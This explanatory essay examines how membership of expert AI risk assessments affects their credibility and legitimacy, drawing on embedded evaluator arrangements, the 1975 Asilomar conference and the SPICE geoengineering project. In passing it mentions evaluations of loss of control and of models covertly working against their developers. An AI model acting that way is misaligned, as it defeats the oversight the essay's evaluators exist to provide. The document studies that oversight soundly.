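# Who takes part in expert assessments of AI risk, and how participation affects their legitimacy

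## What an expert assessment of AI risk is and what makes one legitimate

An expert assessment of AI risk is an organised judgement by selected specialists, issued for others to rely on, about how likely or serious a danger from artificial intelligence is. These dangers range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments use such assessments when deciding what to regulate, and journalists and the public use them to judge how worried to be.

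Hardly any of these users can check the claims themselves. The evidence is technical, part of it concerns systems nobody has built yet, and AI companies keep much of it private. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

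In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also disclosed that the public version of its assessment lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could show others how to speed up development (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

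A reader in that position has to judge the people and the procedure instead. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of how scientific advice reaches decision-makers, calls this judging credibility "by proxy". People look at how the experts worked, who took part and whether the organisations involved have been right before. They also believe a source more readily when others already believe it.

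### The kinds of assessment in use in 2026

Commissioned panels work on instructions from a government or an international body. One such panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the report in November 2023, under an earlier title, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Conferences produce statements that participants sign, as Chinese and Western scientists have done at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

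Surveys put the same questions to a large group. The research group AI Impacts, for example, surveys researchers who have published at the main machine-learning conferences. Forecasting panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly ask their members for probabilities, so that the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens.

Developers also assess their own models, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. A developer has the best access to the evidence but also a stake in the result. Outside evaluators are meant to correct for any bias this causes. They test how a model responds to questions or staged situations, or examine a company's safety procedures. METR, one such evaluator, accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss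 of control*.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer form of outside evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, each leading company would take in "embedded evaluators", an outside team with continuing access like an employee's, to verify that it follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed itself at once, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Later that month six companies signed a White House accord with a looser promise, to work with "an independent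 external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's findings, moreover, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

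Access is only a partial remedy. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Even an evaluator with full access to a developer's offices and systems would face this difficulty.

### Credibility, fairness and acceptance

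People who call an assessment "legitimate" may mean that it is probably right, that its makers followed a fair process, or that the public accepts it. An assessment can meet one of these standards and fail another. Much of the argument about expert panels goes wrong because one side is discussing the evidence while the other is discussing who was invited.

Credibility is how well evidence and argument support an assessment's conclusions. Procedural legitimacy is whether those affected have good reason to accept the process behind the assessment as fair. Perceived legitimacy is whether people actually accept the assessment and the body that produced it. Researchers can measure this through surveys or behaviour.

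*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) sets out the best-known scheme in this area. It argues that scientific advice is more likely to influence action when it is credible, salient and legitimate at once. Advice is salient when it is relevant to a decision somebody has to make. According to the paper, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience because the governments it was written for had little interest in the questions it addressed, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question the shortage of scientists and perspectives from those countries. In this scheme, strength in one quality does not make up for a serious lack of another.

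Cash and colleagues treat all three as judgements by a particular audience, so legitimacy depends on whether an actor *perceives* the process as unbiased and fair. This definition helps explain why people use or ignore advice, but it is less help in deciding whether a trusted panel deserves that trust. Procedural and perceived legitimacy therefore need separate names. Experiments have tested whether changing a panel's membership affects acceptance at all.

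Political scientists also divide legitimacy into input, throughput and output, a scheme developed largely for the European Union. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that work for them. She places throughput legitimacy between the two, and it depends on how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. An expert panel can claim input legitimacy from the elected minister who appointed it, throughput legitimacy from its published minutes and declared interests, or output legitimacy from a record of useful advice. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, holds that good process is indispensable but no substitute for the other two. Procedural legitimacy,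 as defined above, includes both input and throughput. Output legitimacy is close to credibility but differs from it, since a well-founded warning can still lead to a bad policy.

Suppose a regional government wants to let an AI system operate the switches on its electricity grid, and asks eight engineers whether human operators could always override it. The engineers test the system for months and correctly conclude that operators could not override it during a storm. But the government chose all eight from a single firm, met with them in private and never consulted the hospitals and villages that would lose power first. The finding is credible, but the procedure was unfair. If the local papers praise the engineers and nobody asks how they were chosen, the panel also has perceived legitimacy. Now suppose the government starts again with open hearings, a balanced panel and published drafts,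 but nobody on the new panel can read the test logs, and it wrongly declares the system safe. This procedure treats residents fairly but doesn't produce a credible finding. Either report would lack salience if it arrived after the government had signed the contract.

### Five points at which people can be shut out

An assessment's list of members shows only some of the people who influenced it. Exclusion can happen when someone sets the question, chooses the members, decides which evidence to admit, drafts the conclusions, or reviews and publishes the text.

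Framing, or setting the question, comes first and is the hardest to undo. The British-led report covered only advanced, general-purpose AI and only its risks. Pouget and colleagues point out that this excluded facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect societies, as well as the benefits of AI, which many countries care about at least as much as the risks. An expert on facial recognition could have joined the panel and had nothing to contribute within its remit. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower still. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning models covertly working against their developers, and METR's first alignment assessment concerns a single training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but its assessment does not cover whether OpenAI should be doing the run at all.

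Outsiders pay most attention to how the members are chosen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, which experts have called a threat to independence. Accenture had a joint business group with Anthropic before it became an evaluator, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. A measure under discussion to protect trade secrets could also shrink the already small pool of qualified evaluators, because it would stop those embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

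An assessment's rules of evidence can exclude people without naming them. The British-led report relied on published sources its writers judged to be high quality, and had no way to receive confidential company data or the views of the public. The intergovernmental body on biodiversity does admit indigenous and local knowledge. Embedded evaluators see far more than any panel, but Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture from them. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

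Whoever drafts the conclusions can overrule everyone who attended the meetings. In the British-led process, the chair had full editorial control. At the IPCC, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives governments a reason to stand by the text, but a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. Under either system, a member's disagreement with the conclusions may or may not appear in the published text.

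Rules on review and publication determine what outsiders can read. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

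These terms followed a dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under the terms Apollo later announced, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

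### Leaving out critics and leaving out the public

A critic is someone with a reasoned objection to the prevailing view of a group of experts, who may think the group is too alarmed or too relaxed. Leaving critics out mainly makes an assessment less credible, because specialists who share training and assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes, and a critic has the knowledge and motive to find them. A conclusion the group agrees on is more credible if a critic has tried to refute it.

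Members of the public have a claim to be heard, even though most of them could not find the error in a test of a language model, because they will live with the consequences and because how much risk to accept in return for which benefits is not a technical question. Leaving them out is mainly a failure of fairness, and it can happen even when a panel's technical work is faultless. A panel of specialists with strongly opposed views addresses the problem of technical error, but it still leaves out the public.

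The two overlap, because a critic who has been kept out also has a complaint about fairness, and the public sometimes knows things that the experts do not. Cash and colleagues describe a project in south-west Nebraska to model a shrinking aquifer. Farmers helped to choose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and technicians from the local water district supplied readings from the wells. This made the process fairer and the model better. But efforts to improve one can also damage the other. Admitting more interested parties may make the science look politically tainted, while keeping sceptics out to protect its standing may make the process look rigged. A separate literature covers the general case for and against inclusion, which means giving people beyond the usual specialists some power over the questions or conclusions.

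### What follows from a biased guest list

Objections to who took part in an assessment do not show that its conclusion is false. Whether a model can escape its operators' control depends on the model, not on who sits on the committee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this distinction in his attack on Amodei's essay. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks of AI worse. But he observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

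What a biased list does is make the verdict less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some danger is real. A fairly chosen panel would sound the alarm with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not. By Bayes' rule, which gives the size of the update, an alarm from this panel should raise the reader's estimate to about 66 per cent. Now suppose the organisers invited only people who were already alarmed, so that the probabilities are 95 and 90 per cent. The same alarm moves the estimate to about 31 per cent. The reader has learned almost nothing, but has no reason to drop below 30 either. A reassuring verdict from the alarmed panel would be more telling, because it goes against the members' leanings, and would bring the estimate down to about 18 per cent. (All these numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows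 them with any precision.)

The calculation applies when a panel publishes only its conclusion. If the panel also publishes its data and reasoning, a competent reader can weigh them regardless of who wrote them, and a one-sided membership becomes a reason to read closely and look for what is missing. The more of that material is redacted, the less the reader can evaluate and the more they have to rely on who the panel's members are.

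## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In February 1975, about 130 scientists, officials and lawyers, along with about 20 journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had four days to judge the dangers of recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms, and to decide whether work on it should continue. Most of the scientists used the technique or hoped to. Their rules became interim policy in the United States the day after they voted. Scientists in other fields have since treated the meeting as a model, while critics cite it as an example of experts settling a public question among themselves.

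### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and in 1971 his group prepared to join its DNA to bacterial genes. They also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and in the autumn postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the years after the conference, worked from the original tapes and interviews with participants.

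Two years later the technique had become much easier. At a conference in June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer reported on an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to put the hazards on the programme. On the last morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the problem and to publish their request. Singer and Söll wrote the letter, which warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

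At Singer's suggestion, the Academy turned to Berg, whose own experiment had started the worry. He picked six colleagues to examine the risks with him, and the group met for one day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists worldwide to hold off voluntarily on two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could carry it into other cells. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists" early the next year. Everyone observed the pause, even those who disagreed with it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was looking for lessons about AI.

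### Who came and who did not

The phrase "involved scientists" largely determined the guest list. Berg took suggestions but made the final selection himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues give three grounds for an invitation: a session chair had chosen the person, the person was doing or considering recombinant DNA research, or the person had expertise that would help in judging the hazards. They counted 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Other counts differ slightly, mostly in the number of journalists.

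Fredrickson names mainly molecular biologists, along with four lawyers, officials from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric. The journalists had agreed to file nothing until the conference ended.

No public interest group took part, and the organisers did not ask any organisation to send a representative. The closest to such a group was the Hastings Institute, a bioethics centre. Its vice-president and one of its trustees spoke as lawyers. Nobody was listed as a technician, cleaner or union representative, although an escaped organism would probably have reached such people first. Two National Cancer Institute officials who dealt with laboratory hazards did attend.

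Few specialists in infectious disease attended. One was Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public laboratory for intestinal bacteria and had dealt with epidemics. On the second day, a working group presented its proposals on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably all had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later regretted the lack of ecologists with a global point of view.

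This shortage affected credibility as well as fairness. The main fear was that a modified organism would escape, survive and spread, and most molecular biologists did not study how bacteria behave outside a laboratory. The organisers acknowledged this gap in their final text and called for joint research with specialists in bacterial infection and ecology.

### Ruling out weapons and the engineering of humans

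The organisers explicitly kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, although people were already worried about both. One working group still warned about military uses in its paper and recommended an international treaty to ban them. The programme included a session on "ethical and legal concerns", but the lawyers who spoke there focused on regulation and liability.

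Part of the reason was lack of time. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants were fully occupied with what was already possible and gave little thought to dangers more than five years away.

The remaining question was how to stop an experimental organism from escaping a laboratory by accident. Scientists can answer that by matching each experiment to a secure enough room and a weak enough bacterium. Those precautions don't stop a government that intends to release the organism, and they don't help decide whether parents should be able to alter their children's genes. This framing also made molecular biologists the natural people to invite, because nobody knew the experiments better. A meeting about weapons or human embryos would have needed soldiers, diplomats, doctors and patients, and its organisers could not have defended the same invitation list.

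### Four days and a show of hands

Baltimore opened the conference by warning participants that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to. In most sessions, experts presented their work to other experts, as at any scientific meeting. Virologists, plasmid researchers and animal cell researchers each suspected that outsiders would end up restricting their field. Berg, Singer and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, all remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and to have doubts about everyone else's.

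Some participants thought the proposals too strict and others thought them too lax. Watson had signed the 1974 call for a pause, but on the second day he demanded an end to it without the categorical restrictions that the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought his own working group's proposal was too lax. It would have let most experiments with animal virus DNA proceed under existing guidelines for moderately risky tumour viruses. Lewis refused to sign it and attached his own minority report, arguing that researchers should first develop carriers for the DNA that were safe at least in theory. A day later the group issued a unanimous new version that endorsed biological as well as physical protection, and the final rules on animal viruses came close to what Lewis had asked for.

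On the third morning of the conference, participants received an open letter from scientists who were not attending. They belonged to Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part in the decision, and doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. The signatories had relevant expertise. They included bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, and Jonathan Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

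The lawyers spoke that evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained what the courts might do to scientists and their institutions if somebody was harmed. He added that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules, which alarmed his audience. Fredrickson describes scientists uniting to show that they could finish what they had started, and the organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement.

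The organisers had until noon the next day to get their statement accepted. Berg hoped to avoid a series of votes, but Sydney Brenner, an organiser from Cambridge in England, asked for a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Participants then argued over the details of containment until the lunch bell rang, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement.

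One observer counted about four hands against, including those of Watson; Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique with Boyer; and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in bacterial genetics. Waclaw Szybalski and Kourilsky later said that they too had voted no, which would make five. Watson and Lederberg feared too much restriction, and Lederberg had warned earlier that the plasmid group's recommendations might become legislation. Cohen objected to the procedure, saying he could not support something without seeing its wording. Most of the people who wanted a longer pause and a public debate had not been invited.

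The nearly unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Participants voted in front of their colleagues and the press, in the last minutes of the meeting. Grace reports a claim by Henry Bourne, who has written about the period, that some scientists were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. Bourne drew on the recollections of Cohen and Boyer, which may not be typical because both men were critical of the process. But a public show of hands could hardly have revealed such fears.

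The organisers also revised the text after the vote. Participants had agreed that they would do so in line with the ballots and any letters they received, though some disliked the result. The historian Sheldon Krimsky found that one working group disagreed with the recommendations and that the organisers would not publish its view at length. He suspected that they wanted to avoid appearing divided, which might invite others to take control. The published version noted that assessments of the risks "may differ", but did not mention who had voted against the text or why.

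### The rules and their adoption

The organisers published the result as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main principle is that containment should match the estimated risk, with stricter standards at first and looser ones as knowledge improves.

The conference recommended four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. The second banned pipetting by mouth and required safety cabinets for procedures that release droplets into the air. At the third, researchers wore gloves, worked in rooms with reduced air pressure, and used only bacteria and DNA carriers that would struggle to multiply outside the laboratory. The fourth added airlocks, showers and treatment of the outgoing air and waste. Some experiments had to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those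 with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The conference's most inventive contribution was biological containment, the use of weakened organisms as a second barrier in case the first failed. During the meeting, specialists in phages (viruses that infect bacteria) drafted a design for a safer carrier overnight.

On 28 February, the day after the vote, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It did so before the organisers had revised the text or the Academy had reviewed it. The speed is less surprising because Berg's group had asked for this committee in 1974 and the NIH was the conference's main sponsor. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

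### Did the narrow question help?

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, are among the best-known critics of the Asilomar model. They and a co-author made their case in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* when Berg, Baltimore and others were calling for restraint in editing inheritable human genes. They argue that scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best, which leaves a technical question on which the public has to defer to them. Scientists then treat wider objections as signs of ignorance, even though the objectors may understand the science and want a different future.

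Jasanoff and Hurlbut's main example is genetically modified crops. They write that Asilomar did not address the deliberate release of organisms because the scientists felt unable to assess or manage its risks reliably. Companies later put such crops on the market, which led to boycotts, wrecked research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and Hurlbut see these disputes as citizens reopening questions the conference had excluded.

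Parts of this account are too harsh. It describes a "sprinkling" of Europeans, but 51 of the 134 non-press participants (38 per cent) worked outside the United States, most of them in Europe. It is right that nobody came from the developing world. The organisers also warned in their published statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but they offered almost no rules for such use, which tends to support the criticism. It is harder to show that a wider discussion in 1975 would have prevented the later conflicts. The technique had no practical applications yet, and much of the anger over crops concerned patents, trade and corporate power, which inviting a wider range of people to Asilomar could not have settled.

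Berg and Baltimore defend the meeting's narrow scope. Grace reports that both thought its success depended greatly on keeping to scientific issues. They accept that the format does not suit disputes that are not mainly scientific, such as the one over stem cells, where an attempt to repeat Asilomar apparently failed. This concession is significant because it means somebody must first establish that a problem is technical, and at Asilomar the organisers had decided that themselves before the meeting.

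Decent evidence suggests that the rules were workable. Researchers followed them, and so did companies, which had no obligation to. The NIH loosened them as evidence accumulated, which would have been harder with a statute. It is less clear whether the conference's narrow scope made the agreement possible, because Grace's evidence for that comes largely from the organisers, and nobody ran a wider conference for comparison. The organisers had expected even this one to end without a consensus. Dworkin's talk on liability, a subject outside molecular biology, probably did as much to produce the agreement as any scientific session.

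The safe record since 1975 does not prove that the rules protected anyone, because scientists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe all along. If it had been dangerous, the rules would have helped somewhat, but Grace could not establish by how much, and the supposedly weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. She also doubts that people so keen to resume their experiments and avoid outside regulation would have shut down a large part of their field on a suspicion of danger.

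The agreement did not win public acceptance. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the scientists went home thinking they had calmed public fears, but then saw scare headlines across the country. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Years of town meetings, court cases and draft laws followed. Berg maintains that scientists won considerable trust by raising the alarm about their own work and letting reporters watch. He may be right that a scandal uncovered by someone else would have hurt them more, and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

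Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the specialists' judgement more directly. In the summer of 1976 the city council held public hearings on a laboratory that Harvard was planning. The council temporarily stopped the riskier experiments and appointed a review board consisting mostly of non-scientists. After months of listening to researchers on both sides, the board concluded in early 1977 that the work could proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards.

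The members of the Cambridge board, who had no career at stake, looked at the evidence and reached much the same conclusion as the molecular biologists. Their agreement makes the rules more credible and weakens the argument that research could survive only if outsiders were kept away. The review also suggests that residents had been unwilling to trust the conclusion when it came from people who gained by it. Cambridge is only one university city, but its board provides better evidence than anything at Asilomar of how much a fairer procedure would have burdened research. The review delayed work by some months and added a few precautions.

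### The anniversary meeting of 2025

AI researchers have since held two meetings at Asilomar, and in 2025 it hosted another biotechnology conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". About 300 people from 25 countries took part, according to *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a 2026 blog post by Making Science Public. As in 1975, people from government and industry attended, but this time so did social scientists, ethicists, artists, early-career researchers and indigenous organisations. This was a great improvement on 1975 by the standards of responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy approach in which scientists are asked to involve others early.

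The agenda was also broader. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb, who attended, pointed out that the first conference dealt with a single high-stakes safety issue, while the second had five themes. One was research on pathogens and biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had excluded. The others included AI in biotechnology and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

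In 2025, participants produced 27 "entreaties" rather than a common statement. The organisers defined these as humble but urgent requests for engagement. Small groups wrote them, often without consulting one another, and an entreaty needed the support of only 10 per cent of participants to be published. Making Science Public welcomes this arrangement as honest, since nobody had to pretend to a consensus that might not exist, but considers it a drawback that nobody promised anything. The scientists in 1975 bound themselves to a set of restrictions, which the NIH could then turn into official rules, whereas the 2025 entreaties asked other people to act and gave regulators no commitments to ratify.

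The distinction between a promise and an entreaty is useful, but it probably gives too much weight to the promise. A regulator can adopt a good proposal whether or not the people who wrote it have promised to follow it. The NIH could use the 1975 text because it specified which precautions a laboratory should take for which experiment, and because the NIH paid for most of the research. A government might still use an entreaty that was equally detailed.

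The wider guest list did not satisfy everyone either. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, publicised an open statement from groups working on farming, ecology and human genetics. One signatory, the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, traces the problem to 1975, when, in its view, scientists established that they would oversee themselves. GMWatch also objected that journalists had to register with the organisers. Under the threshold for entreaties, the support of 30 people out of 300 could be enough, even if the other 270 thought the entreaty was a mistake.

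## The norm of inclusion in responsible research and innovation, and its test in the SPICE project

In the decades after the 1975 Asilomar meeting, European research policymakers took up the complaint that scientists were settling public questions among themselves. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) makes inclusion part of a researcher's job. In 2011 Britain's research councils tested the idea on the SPICE project's plan to fly a balloon and hosepipe over an airfield in Norfolk.

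### What RRI asks of researchers

The best-known definition of RRI comes from von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*. Von Schomberg, who worked in the European Commission's research directorate, describes RRI as an open exchange in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other". It aims to make both the research and the resulting products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Mutual responsiveness is the most demanding part of the definition. A company that explains its plans to the neighbours and then carries on regardless does not meet it, and neither does a campaign group that would oppose the company whatever it changed.

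Von Schomberg takes his standard of desirability from the goals in the Treaty on European Union. Member states have agreed on these democratically, so officials need not decide what a good life is. But the treaty calls for both a highly competitive economy and a high level of environmental protection, and does not settle what to do when they conflict.

Von Schomberg gives more concrete examples of failure. When Monsanto brought genetically modified soya to Europe in the mid-1990s, regulators looked only at safety, and environmental groups felt they had little influence over where the technology was going. The Dutch government spent 300 million euros over 15 years on electronic patient records, but dealt with privacy so late that the senate voted the project down in 2011. His model of good conduct is the chemical company BASF, which consulted campaigners at length and in January 2012 gave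 up a genetically modified potato it already had permission to grow. This example is awkward because a licensed product never reached the market, and the gain he points to, a better company image, is only perceived legitimacy.

In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten offered a framework closer to a working method, with four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if" about unintended consequences, without claiming to predict them. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions, including the assumption that other people see the problem the same way. Inclusion means involving people beyond the usual specialists. Responsiveness means being able to change a project's direction, or stop it, because of what one learns along the way.

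"Developing a framework for responsible innovation" judges inclusion by three measures taken from the sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors. Intensity is how early outsiders are brought in and how carefully the organisers put the group together. Openness is how diverse the group is and whom its members represent. Quality is how serious and continuous the discussion is. A funder might convene a citizens' jury or put lay members on an expert committee, but either effort fails if the outsiders arrive after the decision, if the organisers pick only people they expect to agree with, or if nobody has to respond to what the outsiders say. The 1975 Asilomar conference would do well on the seriousness of its discussion and badly on openness.

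### The balloon test and its review panel

SPICE stands for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Researchers at several British universities, with the company Marshall Aerospace, wanted to know whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) provided most of the money after a 2010 "sandpit", a workshop where mentors help researchers devise projects and then recommend which to fund. The grant was £1.6 million, according to Cressey's *Nature* news report *Canceled*.

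Most of SPICE was modelling and laboratory work. The exception was a plan to hang a one-kilometre hose from a tethered balloon and pump about 150 litres of water up it, to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. A working system would have been twenty times as high. SPICE is a good test of inclusion because the water could hardly hurt anyone, so conventional safety reviewers would have had little to discuss. Objectors were worried about where the experiment might lead.

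The research councils withheld the money for the flight until a panel had reviewed it, an arrangement known as a stage-gate. Slides published by the US National Academies list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a "civil society actor" and two social scientists. According to the Mail & Guardian, Macnaghten chaired the panel and Owen had designed the process. The SPICE team had no votes, whereas at Asilomar the people who wanted to do the experiments had held most of them.

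The panel applied five criteria. The team had to show that the test was safe, with its main risks identified and managed, and that it complied with the relevant regulations. It also needed a plan for explaining the nature and purpose of SPICE to everyone concerned, a description of the project's possible future uses and effects with a way to revisit that description, and ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

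The councils commissioned social scientists to run workshops on the public's views. *Public engagement on geoengineering research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) first described the workshops, for the stage-gate, and *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) analysed them more fully. Thirty-two people took part, in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and told them only that the subject was how society might respond to climate change. On the first day they discussed four kinds of geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, and heard nothing about SPICE. Before the second day, they explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day the researchers described the balloon, and the participants drew up questions and put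 them to an engineer from the SPICE team.

Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. One thought it a waste of money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked. Others wanted to know who would govern the technique internationally, and several were suspicious of commercial interests without prompting from the researchers.

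The panel met in June 2011. It accepted the team's case on safety and regulation, and was satisfied that the workshops had consulted ordinary citizens properly. It still wanted a communication plan for people living near the airfield, an ongoing review of the risks and ethics of this kind of geoengineering, and talks, not yet held, with interested groups such as environmental organisations.

### Postponement and cancellation

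In September the team told the press that the balloon would fly in October. The ETC Group, which had earlier campaigned against nanotechnology, led environmental groups including Friends of the Earth in a letter to the climate minister, Chris Huhne. Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* reports that they argued the test broke a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity and would weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations. By the end of that week the flight was on hold.

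The campaigners seemed to have stopped it, but Matthew Watson, the Bristol Earth scientist who led SPICE, denied this. He wrote on his blog that the decision came before the letter arrived and was meant to give the team time to finish the talks the panel had asked for (Watson, 2011). He had an interest in saying so, but the panel's requests in June fit his account.

Macnaghten and Owen later conceded in *Nature* that the framework should have been in place before the project began, that nobody should have announced a date until the team had met the criteria, and that support for the social research should have come earlier. Watson broadly agreed. He thought social scientists should have been at the sandpit, and complained that his team had needed clearer signals that a stage-gate was likely. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Peter Cox, who directed the sandpit, recalled that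 the stage-gate dated from when SPICE was set up. If both accounts are right, whoever decided on the stage-gate did not make sure the researchers understood it.

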